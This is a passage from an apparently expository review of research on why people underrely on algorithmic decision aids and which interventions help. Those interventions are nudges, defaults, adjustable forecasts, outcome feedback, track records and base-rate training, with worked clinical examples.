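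Before the nudges were introduced, clinicians never saw the algorithm's estimates, so they could not have been underrelying on them. The trial therefore does not show that nudges corrected underreliance. It compared clinicians who had no aid with clinicians who had an aid and several nudges, and some of the increase must come simply from telling busy clinicians which patients were likely to die soon. To measure what the nudges added, the researchers would have had to give every clinician the list and nudge only some of them.

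The trial also cannot separate the effects of its individual nudges. Manz and colleagues acknowledge this, but suspect that sending the texts by default mattered most. Peer comparison is a weaker candidate because all the clinicians had already been receiving it. For about a year before the trial, they got weekly emails with bar charts of their own conversations and their colleagues', and these continued until the new emails replaced them. The 3.6% is therefore the rate among clinicians who already knew how they compared.

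All the clinicians had also been trained, at least three months before the trial began. The training taught them how to hold the conversation, not how to weigh a prediction, so it was a boost, but to a different skill from the one that matters for underreliance. It may still have been essential, because a reminder is of little use to a clinician who doesn't know how to start the conversation.

Finally, a clinician can act on a flag without trusting it. She may hold the conversation because the text arrived as the patient sat down, because she was near the bottom of the table last week, or because she already thought the patient was dying. To tell these cases apart, we would need her own estimate of each patient's risk before she saw the list, which the trial didn't collect. We therefore don't know how well clinicians discriminated between correct and incorrect flags. They spoke to more of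 the patients who went on to die, but also to more patients of every kind, and the rates don't show whether they passed over the flagged patients for whom the algorithm was wrong.

### Testing the parts

A later trial in the same health system, *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer* (Takvorian, Gabriel and colleagues, 2024), separated some of the bundle's components. The list and the reminders had become routine by 2021, so the trial kept them for everyone. It added weekly peer comparisons for randomly selected clinical teams. Separately, it sent randomly selected patients a three-question message before their appointment to prepare them for the conversation. All 4,450 patients had a predicted risk of 10% or more.

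Within six months, 11.2% of patients had a conversation on record when the researchers added nothing, compared with 11.5% with either peer comparison or the message to patients alone. With both, the figure was 14.1%, a gain that only just reached statistical significance. The trial could reliably have detected only a large effect of peer comparison, roughly a doubling, so it may have missed a small one. Still, the result fits the earlier trial, in which the rate of conversations stayed very low during a year of bar charts, and the list and the reminders were probably responsible for most of the effect.

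Even with both additions, more than 80% of these high-risk patients had no recorded conversation, and Takvorian and colleagues raise the possibility that there is a limit to what nudges can achieve. Some of these patients' clinicians may have disagreed with the algorithm for good reasons. Others may have been short of time or afraid of upsetting the patient, problems that another email would not have solved.

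Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) tested a much stronger default, applied to the decision itself, in *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer*. Their trial included 562 patients with advanced lung or digestive cancers at 15 community clinics in Tennessee. An algorithm based on national guidelines identified patients who might need palliative care, which is specialist care for symptoms and quality of life. At seven of the clinics, the patient's clinician received a message explaining why the patient qualified. Unless the clinician objected within 48 hours, a nurse telephoned the patient and offered an appointment. To object, the clinician had to reply with a reason, so this default is near the limit of what counts as easy to avoid.

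In the clinics with the default, 43.9% of patients saw a palliative care specialist within 12 weeks, compared with 8.3% in the others. Peer comparison can't explain the gap, because clinicians in both groups had been receiving it for two years. Saved labour might explain much of it. The nurse took over the explaining and booking, so the default's measured effect would include patients whose clinicians had always meant to refer them but never found the time.

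It is unclear whether the clinicians objected in the right cases. They objected for 31 of 296 patients, most often because the symptoms seemed too mild, and these patients did not differ meaningfully from the rest in their recorded characteristics. The objections may have been close to random, or, as one would hope, the clinicians may have known things that were not in the records, but 31 cases are too few to tell. The clinicians also had little chance to catch the algorithm's mistakes, because research staff first checked each patient's chart and removed those the algorithm had scored wrongly. A hospital that applied such a default to the algorithm's unchecked output would have to rely on its clinicians to catch these mistakes.

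The benefit to patients was mixed. Of the patients who died, 6.5% had received cancer drugs in their last two weeks, compared with 16.1% in the other clinics. Quality of life did not improve, but about half of the follow-up questionnaires were missing.

### What experience does to a default

Defaults usually work outside medicine as well. Roth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 58 studies that found a large average effect of 0.68 standard deviations. But this average combines very different choices, and it would be too high if researchers who found no effect were less likely to publish. It also measures only how often people took the default, not whether they took it in the right cases.

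Some defaults in that literature backfired. When a clinic booked people a repeat colonoscopy by default, fewer of them turned up. In another study, parents were less willing to have their sons vaccinated against human papillomavirus at school when vaccination was the default. Accepting either default meant putting up with something unpleasant now to avoid an unlikely harm later. Roth and colleagues suspected that people learn from experience to reject such defaults, and ran two experiments to test this.

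In the first, 180 people chose between two buttons 100 times. One button was labeled "recommended default for most users", and after each choice participants saw what both buttons had paid. For some participants, the default always paid 0.1 points more than the alternative. For the others, the alternative paid 1 point more than the default in 90% of rounds and 10 points less in the remaining 10%. The default therefore looked like the wrong choice in most rounds, although it was still better by 0.1 points on average (0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1).

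At the start, 73% of people took the default. Over the whole experiment, those for whom it was always better took it 88% of the time, while those whom it protected from rare losses took it only 36% of the time. In the second experiment, the default was already selected, which raised initial acceptance to 90%, but among people with the protective default it fell to 38% by the third round. The buttons changed places at random, so someone who ignored the label would have picked the default half the time, and the lower rates show that many participants were avoiding good advice.

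Roth and colleagues' explanation is that people judge a default by a few similar past cases. If a loss occurs in 10% of rounds, a sample of five rounds contains at least one loss only 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). In the other 59% of samples, the default appears to have had a drawback without preventing any loss.

This is a serious problem for the many decision aids that recommend precautions. Suppose a score recommends a scan for every patient with a 5% chance of a dangerous clot. The advice may be sound, but 19 scans in 20 will find nothing, and a doctor who sees each result may come to regard the ticked box as a nuisance. The experiments involved small stakes and unlabelled gambles, whereas a doctor who has seen a patient die of a clot may remember it for longer than five cases. Still, the experiments suggest that a default that works in a short trial could weaken as people gain experience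 with it, and that quick feedback might speed this up. The participants couldn't have shown discrimination, because nothing warned them which rounds would bring a loss.

### Decoys and wording

Marketers often use decoys. In a well-known demonstration, 32 of 100 students chose a combined print and digital magazine subscription over a cheaper digital one. Another 100 students also had a third option, print alone at the same price as the combination. Nobody chose print alone, but 84 chose the combination.

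Lorenz (2022), in *Impact of the Decoy Effect on Algorithm Aversion*, tried the same approach with algorithms. In each of ten rounds, 160 German students either decided for themselves whether to invest or save a small sum, or let a "robo-adviser" decide. They knew the robo-adviser was right 70% of the time. Half of them could also choose a second robo-adviser that was right only 60% of the time, which Lorenz expected to make the better one look more attractive.

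Adding a worse algorithm as a decoy had no effect. Students chose the better algorithm in 42.25% of decisions without the decoy and 42.63% with it. The decoy also didn't make them more forgiving after the algorithm made a mistake. The students' own decisions were right only 44% of the time, and those who never used an algorithm earned €5.12 on average, compared with €7.27 for those who always did. This is one experiment with one task, but the result is clear enough to suggest that offering a bad tool alongside a good one does little to get people to use the good one.

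Small changes in how advice is presented have had more success. Lorenz cites studies in which people were more willing to use an algorithm when it answered faster or gave its estimates to more decimal places. He regards the known remedies as limited in their effect, and these two can also increase reliance on wrong estimates. Extra decimals, for example, do not make an estimate more accurate, so someone who follows "71.43" more readily than "71" will do so even when the number is wrong.

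### Letting people adjust the forecast

Giving people a little control over an algorithm has a much larger effect. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked 288 people to predict how 20 real school pupils had ranked, from 1 to 100, on a mathematics test. Participants could use a statistical model, which they knew missed by 17.5 places on average. The share who chose the model was 32% when they had to use its forecasts unchanged or not at all, and 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 places.

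How much people could change the model's forecasts hardly mattered. In a later experiment with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they could not alter its forecasts. That rose to 71% when they could move them by up to 10 or up to 5 places, and 68% when the limit was 2. They seem to have wanted the ability to step in, since most did not use all the freedom they had.

Their accuracy improved, but only because they used the model more. Dietvorst and colleagues note that participants often made its forecasts worse. In their last experiment, people who chose to make adjustments of up to 10 places missed by 17.9 places on average, about the same as those who left the model alone (18.2). People who chose to adjust it freely missed by 20.3, and those who ignored it by 24.5. These groups picked their own method, so the comparison is rough, but nothing in it suggests that people could tell which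 forecasts needed correcting. The limit on adjustment helped by keeping them from making the forecasts much worse.

This intervention does not fit the definition of a nudge well, because a nudge changes how the options look and here the researchers added a new option. It isn't a boost either, because nobody learned to forecast or to judge the model. The two-place version comes closest to a nudge, since the freedom it offers barely affects accuracy and works by making the same forecasts easier to accept.

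One change in attitude lasted. People who had been able to adjust the model in a first round of forecasts were more satisfied with the process and took the model's errors more calmly. When they could choose again, 30% opted to use the model unadjusted, compared with 12% of those who had been forced to accept it unchanged.

The finding matters most to an organisation that is considering taking the final decision away from its staff. It applies less to most decision aids, because their users can already depart from the advice. The doctor with the sepsis score, for example, can depart from it as far as she likes. She is like the participants in the first experiment who saw every forecast and could use it as they pleased, and who did better than those who faced an all-or-nothing choice. The finding also suggests that a hospital could limit how far doctors may depart from a score without losing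 their goodwill, but such a limit would block the large corrections that a doctor with private information needs to make.

### Explanations and confidence

An AI system can also steer people through the reasons it gives. Fukuchi and Yamada (2024), in *Should XAI Nudge Human Decisions with Explanation Biasing?*, describe a system that predicts how a user will react to each explanation and adjusts the emphasis to move the user towards the decision it favours. In their experiment, 51 people traded simulated shares for 45 virtual days. A small robot read out reasons the price might rise, fall or stay level, and stressed some of them by raising its voice, swinging its arm and lighting up its eyes.

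The researchers later sorted the participants by how they had traded. Sixteen followed the system closely and earned the most. Another 14 followed it but reacted too slowly when it changed course, and lost money. Ten traded little and did fairly well. The remaining 11 began by doing roughly the opposite of the system's strategy, and did worst. Fukuchi and Yamada conclude that the strength of such a nudge should depend on the user. Their analysis had no comparison group without emphasis, so it can't show how much the robot's gestures contributed. The system's strategy was also good throughout, so the study didn't test whether participants could tell good advice from bad.

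A designer could instead overstate the aid's confidence to offset people's habit of discounting it. Suppose a doctor puts a patient's risk at 20%, the aid estimates 60%, and she moves a quarter of the way, to 30%. If the screen had shown 90%, the same habit would have taken her to 37.5%, closer to the aid's real estimate. But the aid's confidence is one of the few clues she has about when to overrule it. If it shows 90% both for patients at 60% and for patients at 85%, she can't tell weak advice from strong. And once she notices that a displayed 90% comes true only six times in ten, she will have good reason to discount everything the aid shows her.

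A more promising approach adapts to the user's trust and tries to correct both underreliance and overreliance. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had laypeople answer science questions and doctors diagnose patients from written symptoms. Each participant worked through 30 problems with a simulated AI assistant, answering each problem before and after seeing its advice. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the assistant before moving to the next problem.

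The doctors' errors depended heavily on how much they trusted the assistant. When trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% at other times. When trust was high, they accepted 26% of its wrong ones, compared with 8% when trust was lower. The researchers therefore had the assistant argue for its answer when trust was low and against it when trust was high. Across the two tasks, this cut inappropriate reliance (both kinds of error combined) by up to 38% and raised accuracy by up to 20%.

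Of the methods in this section, this method has the best evidence of improved discrimination, because the researchers counted underreliance and overreliance separately and the final decisions got better. The explanations may have worked by giving people something to think about when they were least inclined to think. Simply making people wait reduced overreliance but not underreliance, so a doctor who distrusts the aid needs a reason to reconsider as well as the time.

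The figures are the best results from small groups, with 20 doctors in each condition. The assistant was also right slightly less often than the doctors were on their own (71% against 74%), and an aid that is clearly better than its users might call for a different balance. The method also depends on knowing how much the user trusts the aid at a given moment. Srinivasan and Thomason could not infer this accurately from people's behaviour, so for now the assistant has to ask after every case, which few doctors would tolerate on a busy night shift.

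## Do outcome feedback and track records correct underreliance?

The doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment learned the right diagnosis after every case, but they still rejected most of the assistant's correct advice when their trust in it was low. In several experiments, outcome feedback of this kind has worsened underreliance, even though it seems an obvious boost because it lets people see how good the aid is. A track record, which summarises the same results, looks more promising, but the evidence for it is limited.

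### Why feedback can backfire

Dietvorst and colleagues' forecasting studies suggest why people turn against an accurate model after seeing it perform. In the first study, 361 people played the role of a business school admissions officer and used application data to predict how each student had later ranked among classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. Each participant first saw the results of 15 of the model's forecasts, 15 of their own, both, or neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own for ten more students would determine a bonus of up to $10.

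Across the five studies, 741 people saw both sets of results, and the model had done better for 83% of them. Seeing the model do better did not cancel the effect, even in an air travel task where people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's.

Unrealistic expectations explain part of it. In the air travel task, people ranked American states by their number of departing passengers. Those who had seen no results expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it placed six. Seeing ten results was enough to show people this gap. Those who had seen no results also overrated themselves, expecting to place about 17 states exactly right when people actually got two. However, seeing their own results did not significantly lower people's confidence in their own forecasts.

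Participants also rated themselves better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Someone who believes this can expect her own errors to shrink with practice but the model's to persist. But in the second study, where all 206 participants saw both sets of results, people barely improved. Their forecasts missed by an average of 29.1 percentiles during feedback and 28.6 afterwards, while the model's missed by about 22.6 both times.

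Participants in these studies had to use either the model or their own judgement for every student. *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task* (Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, 1986) had already reported a similar effect when people could decide case by case. Its participants judged from three grades whether a student had won honours. They were given a simple rule, which was to answer yes if at least two of the grades were As. The rule was right 70% of the time, and the researchers warned one group that people who try to beat it usually do worse. Most participants departed from it anyway and scored lower than the rule would have. Participants who got feedback departed from it more than those who did not.

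Feedback on a rule that is right 70% of the time shows people every error, and when they see three errors in ten, they will find it hard not to try to correct them. Suppose someone overrules the rule in one case in five, without knowing which cases it gets wrong. She will be right in 70% of the cases where she follows it and 30% of those where she doesn't, or 62% overall (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3). Yet three in ten of her departures will succeed, and each success will look like evidence that she spotted something the rule missed.

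Feedback at work also makes the score's mistakes easier to see than the mistakes it prevents. When the doctor follows an alarm and the patient turns out to be well, she sees that the score led to an unnecessary test. When she keeps a patient with sepsis whom she would have sent home without the score, she sees no error, and a week later she may remember having suspected sepsis all along. She can count these prevented mistakes only if she wrote down beforehand what she would have done without the score.

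### How many outcomes a user needs

Even a user who weighs every outcome fairly needs a lot of them. Suppose the doctor knows that she is right in 70% of cases and wants to find out whether the score is better. If its true accuracy is 85%, she needs about 64 outcomes to tell. If it is 80%, she needs about 153. These figures assume the usual statistical standards: an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and a 5% chance of seeing one where there is none. The calculation is

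n = [(1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3) + 0.84 × √(p × (1 − p))) / (p − 0.7)]²

where p is the score's true accuracy, 1.96 comes from the two-sided 5% test and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection.

A doctor who learns five outcomes a week would need about three months to see 64 outcomes and about seven months to see 153. Short runs can mislead her. Over ten cases, a score with 85% accuracy has an 18% chance of getting seven or fewer right, which would make it look no more accurate than she is.

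The doctor may also be uncertain of her own accuracy. In the earlier invented example, the score alone was right for 23 patients in 100, and the doctor alone was right for 8. If she knew neither accuracy in advance, she would need about 106 patients with both her judgment and the score's prediction to establish that the score was more accurate. If she instead compared her results on one group of patients with the score's results on another, she would need about 121 patients in each group.

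She doesn't have to wait for proof before adjusting her opinion, however. A standard formula combines a first impression with the evidence so far, and Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, use it as a benchmark for how people ought to learn about an AI system:

new estimate = (S·p0 + c) / (S + c + f)

Here p0 is the accuracy she expected before seeing any results, and S is the number of cases that would carry as much weight with her as that expectation. The aid has been right c times and wrong f times.

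Suppose she initially thinks the score is right half the time (p0 = 0.5) and holds this view as firmly as if she had already seen ten cases (S = 10). She then sees it get 17 out of 20 cases right. Her new estimate should be (10 × 0.5 + 17) / (10 + 17 + 3) = 22/30, or 73%. This is below the 85% she just observed but slightly above her own 70%, so she now has some reason to prefer the score. If she held her initial view more firmly (S = 40), the same results would raise her estimate only to 62%.

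Her estimate should rise from 73.3% to 74.2% if the score gets the next case right, and fall to 71.0% if it gets the case wrong. An error changes her estimate nearly three times as much as a success because she was expecting a success. Some of the weight people give a single error is therefore reasonable, and the better they think the aid is, the more an error should count. But the formula does not justify treating their own errors more leniently.

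An accurate record moves people's estimates towards the aid's real accuracy, whether they started too low or too high. The same 20 results that raise a sceptic's estimate from 50% to 73% would lower an enthusiast's from 95% to 88%, if both held their initial views equally firmly. Feedback should therefore raise trust only among people who underrate the aid to begin with.

### When reliance starts high

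Many chatbot users seem to start out enthusiastic. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and got about half of them right. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and answered those again. In the first three experiments, the adviser was a language model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was correct. Depending on the condition, the adviser was right in all of the first four conversations, in half of them or in none. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

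The third experiment, with 420 students, gives the clearest comparison because the researchers randomly chose which students got feedback after each conversation. For the fifth conversation, they picked the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the assistant always argued for a wrong answer. Some students got a one-line hint from the assistant instead of a conversation.

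| Students who switched to the assistant's wrong answer | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

With feedback, students relied far more on an assistant that had been right than on one that had been wrong. Without feedback, the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. The second experiment also gave no feedback, and used questions that students were unsure about. The assistant persuaded 89% of them after being wrong four times in a row and 90% after being right every time.

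The 67% is less encouraging than it looks, because each of those students gave up a correct answer, held with great confidence, for a wrong one. They had learned from four good results that the assistant was good, but not when to doubt it. Without feedback, 38% switched, so the good record seems to have raised reliance considerably, and all of the added reliance here was overreliance. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) warns that people who trust an AI system too much can do worse than either the system or a person alone.

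Feedback otherwise did more to lower reliance than to raise it. The fourth experiment gave everyone feedback and compared GPT-5 with human advisers. In the first conversation, before either had a track record, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it, and the human advisers persuaded 50%. After four right answers, GPT-5 persuaded 90%, a rise that could be due to chance. After two right and two wrong, it persuaded 55%. A fairer starting rate, adjusted for how often the adviser was arguing for the right answer, is 74%, which makes the rise to 90% larger, but the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance. Human advisers became barely more persuasive after a good record.

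These experiments are a poor guide to correcting underreliance for two reasons. First, the participants had little distrust to overcome, had no money at stake, and held all five conversations in one session. A doctor with a settled opinion of her own may start with much less trust and so have more to gain from seeing good results. Second, no assistant in the experiments had the record of a good but imperfect aid. An aid that is right 85% of the time would mostly show its users good results but occasionally surprise them with an error, and in Dietvorst and colleagues' studies people abandoned imperfect models.

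Jones and colleagues also found that people can notice bad advice without trusting the adviser less. In the first four rounds of the third experiment's conversations without feedback, the assistant persuaded 81% of the students who disagreed with it when it argued for a true answer, and 48% when it argued for a false one. Students had resisted about half of the falsehoods, yet they were no warier of the assistant in the fifth round. They may have been sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable, which would explain why outside confirmation mattered so much.

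Even that confirmation did not always change what people did. In the first experiment, students who had seen the assistant proved wrong four times rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7. When it then disagreed with them about a question they were unsure of, 61% still took its advice.

### Beliefs that do not seem to move

Biswas and colleagues examined how people's opinions of an AI system change from one outcome to the next. They reanalysed an experiment in which each of 240 people did 30 tasks with AI help, ten each in grammar, travel planning and answering questions about pictures. After each task, participants learned whether the AI had been right and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right in future. Of the 7,200 ratings, 67.3% were identical to the one before.

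The two-thirds of the feedback that left ratings unchanged may still have changed participants' beliefs. In the worked example, a success after 20 earlier results should raise the doctor's estimate by less than one point. If she thinks in round numbers, she will leave the slider where it is. Other people may leave it there because they are tired or don't think so small a change is worth reporting. Participants were more likely to change their rating the more an outcome differed from what they expected. This would happen if small changes of mind went unreported, but it would also happen if people ignored small surprises altogether, and these data are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

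When people changed their ratings, they moved them about as far as the updating formula implies. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the figure was 0.95 for ratings that changed and 0.49 for all ratings. The higher figure excludes ratings that did not change, so it does not show that people are excellent learners. The lower figure combines how often people revise their opinion with how far they revise it.

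Some people probably did fail to learn. Those whose ratings never changed had seen outcomes just as surprising as everyone else's. On average, their ratings at the end of a task were 29.5 points away from the AI's actual accuracy, compared with 21.1 for the others. The AI's successes were also less likely to change a rating than equally surprising errors were. This resembles how harshly people judged errors in the forecasting studies, although people who already rated the AI near 100 had little room to raise their ratings.

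If a hospital sends a doctor a message after every patient, her opinion of the score could therefore stay almost the same for weeks and then drop after one bad miss. Biswas and colleagues suggest testing summaries of cumulative performance instead, which would at least save her from keeping count.

### Track records

The simplest track record is one figure for the aid's accuracy. Jones and colleagues cite several experiments in which people relied more on systems that researchers had described as more accurate. In an experiment by Bigman and Gray, people preferred a human doctor to an equally good algorithm, but changed their preference when they learned that the algorithm was better. In other experiments, however, participants overruled aids described as more than 90% accurate. A figure for the aid alone also doesn't show people how their own accuracy compares. Someone who hears that an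 aid is right 70% of the time and believes that she is right 80% of the time has a sensible reason to ignore it.

In experiments at the University of New South Wales, students judged whether a cloud of moving dots was drifting left or right. They could ask for advice from an algorithm, which they knew was right 70% of the time whether the display was easy or hard. Without help, the students were right about 95% of the time on easy displays but did barely better than guessing on hard ones. The best strategy was therefore to ignore the algorithm on easy displays and follow it on every hard one.

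The students found roughly half of this strategy. In an experiment with 162 of them, they asked for advice on only 8% of easy displays, and they often overruled the algorithm when it was wrong about one. On hard displays, they asked only 30% to 40% of the time, and their accuracy was 61%, compared with an expected 70% from always following the algorithm. The students could tell which displays they needed help with, but once they had asked for help with a hard one, they usually accepted the answer whether it was right or wrong.

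After each block of 80 displays, half of the students saw a summary of how accurate they had been on the easy displays and on the hard ones. Overall, the summaries made no difference to how often students asked for advice. But among students who had not practised on hard displays beforehand, those who saw the summaries asked less often (15% of all displays, compared with 24%). The researchers suspect that these students were using the summaries to follow their own improvement. Practice on hard displays, with feedback on each one, was more effective. Students who had practised asked for advice on 40% of the hard displays in the main task, compared with 30% for those who had not.

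A further experiment, with 65 students, showed the algorithm's accuracy next to the student's own in every summary. Students now asked for advice on 47% of hard displays. A second group, which was also told explicitly that they would do best to follow the algorithm on every hard display, asked on 56%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups were still less than 70% accurate on those displays. Everyone saw the two records together, and the researchers had also changed the payments, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the comparison. Some students said they wanted to compete with the algorithm, which a better summary would not change.

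Early errors did not deter the students as they had the forecasters. Students who happened to see the algorithm make many mistakes at the start later asked for its advice about as often as the others. The researchers think this is because the students knew in advance that it would be wrong 30% of the time. Dietvorst and colleagues had told their participants only that thoughtful analysts had built a sophisticated model, which encourages high expectations. The tasks were very different, so the comparison is loose, but a warning is easy to give. An aid that is right 85% of the time has a 56% chance of making at least one error in its first five cases (1 − 0.85⁵), and a doctor who knows this has less reason to lose confidence in the aid after an early error.

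None of these experiments included a later test with an unfamiliar aid and no track record. They show how people use a particular aid after seeing its results, but not whether people learned to judge aids in general.

### Designing a track record

If an aid's accuracy stays the same, the most useful addition to its track record is the user's own record on the same cases. The hospital can compile this only if the doctor enters her judgement before she sees the aid's score. Doing that for every patient would be tiresome, but a random sample would be enough. The panel could also show how her accuracy has changed over time, since people who forgive their own errors often do so because they expect to improve.

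The panel should give the number of cases as well as the percentage. A score that was right in 17 of 20 cases and one that was right in 170 of 200 both have a record of 85%. By a standard calculation, the first record is compatible with a true accuracy between about 64% and 95%, and the second with one between about 79% and 89%. The hospital could judge the score sooner by pooling results from many doctors, but the doctor's own record will grow slowly. The panel should make clear how little anyone can conclude about her from 20 cases.

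An overall figure can make the doctor rely on the score more, but she needs results by type of case to decide when to overrule it. Suppose that 20 of the 100 patients in the invented example were taking a drug that makes the heart race.

| Patients | Doctor right | Score right |
|---|---|---|
| Not taking the drug (80) | 56 (70%) | 77 (96%) |
| Taking the drug (20) | 14 (70%) | 8 (40%) |
| All (100) | 70 (70%) | 85 (85%) |

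She would learn from the bottom row to follow the score, which would give her 85 correct diagnoses. She could learn from the two rows above it to follow the score for most patients and her own judgment for those on the drug. This would give her 77 + 14 = 91 correct diagnoses, close to the 93 she would reach with perfect discrimination.

A track record can also separate results by what the score recommended. The sepsis score from the opening example was right in only 8 of the 17 cases where it raised an alarm, but in 81 of the 83 where it did not. A doctor deciding whether to trust an alarm needs the 8-in-17 figure, though she may need some training to interpret it.

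Splitting the track record into categories requires more cases. If one patient in five takes the drug, the hospital needs about 320 patients to collect 64 who do. A designer who divides the results into a dozen categories will fill the panel with differences due to luck, and a doctor who acts on them will overrule the score for no good reason. It makes more sense to choose two or three categories in advance, on medical grounds, and to leave each one blank until it has enough cases.

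Delayed outcomes can also bias a track record. The Pennsylvania cancer algorithm predicts death within 180 days. If a flagged patient dies after three weeks, the outcome is known at once, but if she survives, it isn't known until the 180 days have passed. A panel that added each case as soon as its outcome was known would therefore count deaths sooner than survivals and make the flags look more accurate than they were. The designer can avoid this by counting only patients whom the algorithm assessed more than 180 days ago, and can print the dates so that clinicians know how old the figures are.

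Roth and colleagues' experiments suggest that prompt results can also cause problems when the aid recommends precautions. A summary of hundreds of cases would include the rare ones in which the precaution was needed. For example, if 5% of scans find a clot, a summary of 400 scans would show about 20 clots.

Doctors do not learn the outcome of every case. Suppose the score raises 100 alarms, of which 47 are correct. The doctor acts on 40 and finds sepsis in 25. She dismisses the other 60 and sends those patients home, although 22 have sepsis. If those 22 go to another hospital, her records will show the score's 15 false alarms but none of her own misses. The records will also omit the 38 false alarms she correctly dismissed, so the score will appear to be right in 63% of its alarms (25 of 40) instead of 47%. Both the score and the doctor will therefore look more accurate than they are, and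 she cannot tell from her records which to trust.

The hospital could telephone a random 20 of the 60 patients a week later. It would expect to find about seven who turned out to have sepsis, and multiplying that number by three would give a fair estimate of her misses. Treatment can also hide outcomes. If the score predicts that a patient will deteriorate and the doctor responds with prompt antibiotics that prevent it, the alarm looks false in the records. The panel should list such cases as unresolved, because counting them as errors would understate the score's accuracy in the cases where it helped patients most.

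## Does training in base rates help people judge an aid?

A doctor can lose confidence in a good aid after seeing an accurate record of its performance if she doesn't consider the base rate. Suppose an algorithm like the one in the Pennsylvania trial assesses 1,000 patients with cancer, of whom 100 will die within six months. It has the same error rates as the score in the sepsis problem, so it flags 80 of those 100 and wrongly flags 90 of the other 900. More than half of its 170 alarms are therefore false, and the doctor may conclude that it is no better than tossing a coin.

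Flipping a coin for each patient would do much worse. It would flag about half of them, 50 who will die and 450 who won't, so only 10% of its alarms would be right. The algorithm is right in 47% of its alarms (80 of 170), so a flagged patient's risk is nearly five times the average. Of the 830 patients it doesn't flag, only 20 will die, a risk of 2.4%.

Whether a 47% risk is high enough to act on depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If failing to talk to a dying patient about her wishes is four times as bad as having the talk too early, a conversation is worth holding whenever the risk is above 20%, where the expected harms are equal (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1). If an early talk counts as one point of harm and a missed talk as four, talking to nobody does 400 points of harm, talking to everybody does 900, and following the flags does 170 (20 missed talks × 4 + 90 early talks). A doctor who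 ignores the algorithm because most of its alarms are false gives up a large benefit.

### How people misread an alarm

A doctor who hears that the algorithm catches 80% of the patients who die may assume that 80% of its alarms are correct. Steib, Büchter and colleagues (2025), in *How to teach Bayesian reasoning*, list this among several well-known errors, and cite research in which physicians and HIV counsellors thought a positive test meant certain infection when the real chance was about 70%. Someone who makes this mistake trusts each alarm too much at first, then sees far more false alarms than she expected, and may give up on an aid that is performing as its designers said it would.

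Other errors on the list lead directly to underreliance. In the cancer example, a doctor who only multiplies the base rate by the detection rate would put a flagged patient's chance of cancer at 8%, and so would think that patient safer than the average patient. A doctor who instead uses the share of all patients that the algorithm flags would put the chance at 17%.

Base-rate training should therefore lower some people's trust in an alarm and raise other people's. A doctor who expects 80% of alarms to be right should trust each one less after a good course, but she may also be less likely to abandon the algorithm when false alarms occur.

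### Bayes' rule in counts

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. For the cancer algorithm, with the vertical bar meaning "given", it is

P(dies | flag) = P(dies) × P(flag | dies) / [P(dies) × P(flag | dies) + P(survives) × P(flag | survives)]

= (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.08 / 0.17 = 47%

As in the sepsis problem, counts make the same answer easier to calculate: 80 / (80 + 90). Psychologists call counts natural frequencies when they come from following one group of people and are not rescaled. If the doctor rescaled "90 of 900" to "10 of 100" and combined it with "80 of 100", she would lose the base rate and wrongly calculate that 80 of 90 alarms, or 89%, were right.

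Counts also let a doctor adapt the calculation to each patient, who is seldom average. For example, she may be able to place a patient in a low-, average- or high-risk group before seeing the score.

| Deaths among 1,000 such patients | Correct alarms | False alarms | Risk with an alarm | Risk without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 80 | 90 | 47% | 2.4% |
| 300 | 240 | 70 | 77% | 8.7% |

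With the 20% threshold, she should act on an alarm for a patient in the second or third group, but not for one in the first. Understanding base rates could therefore improve her discrimination as well as her overall opinion of the algorithm. The table assumes that the algorithm's error rates are the same in each group and that she judges the risk from information the algorithm has not used. If she and the algorithm both rely on the same blood test, she will count it twice.

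### What the courses achieve

Few people can do this calculation without instruction. A 2017 meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs, which Steib and colleagues summarise, found that about 5% of people solved such problems when they saw probabilities and about 25% when they saw natural frequencies. Experts generally did no better than others. A hospital that only reprints its figures as counts should therefore expect most of its doctors to get the calculation wrong.

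The best-known attempt to teach the skill is Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer's *Teaching Bayesian Reasoning in Less Than Two Hours* (2001). Their computer tutorial taught some people to turn probabilities into counts and others to put probabilities into Bayes' formula. People who learned to use counts improved more, especially in later tests. Proponents of boosting cite this experiment as an example of a skill that had not faded after 15 weeks.

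In a comparison of four teaching methods, students taught with counts also did better in the longer run. *Comparing Bayes's Theorem to Frequency-Based Approaches to Teaching Bayesian Reasoning* (Ruscio, 2003) describes 113 students who learned to solve a mammogram problem with Bayes's formula, a two-by-two table, a grid of people or a tree of counts. All four groups did equally well on new problems straight afterwards, but four weeks later the formula group solved fewer than the others.

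Steib and colleagues ran a larger test with 255 law students and 260 medical students. They tested four courses, which took 32 minutes on average, and included a group that took no course. One course taught counts alone, and another taught the probability tree familiar from school. The other two combined counts with a diagram. One used a "double tree", which splits a group of people by their true condition and then by their test result, and regroups them at the bottom by test result. The other used a "unit square", in which areas represent the sizes of the groups.

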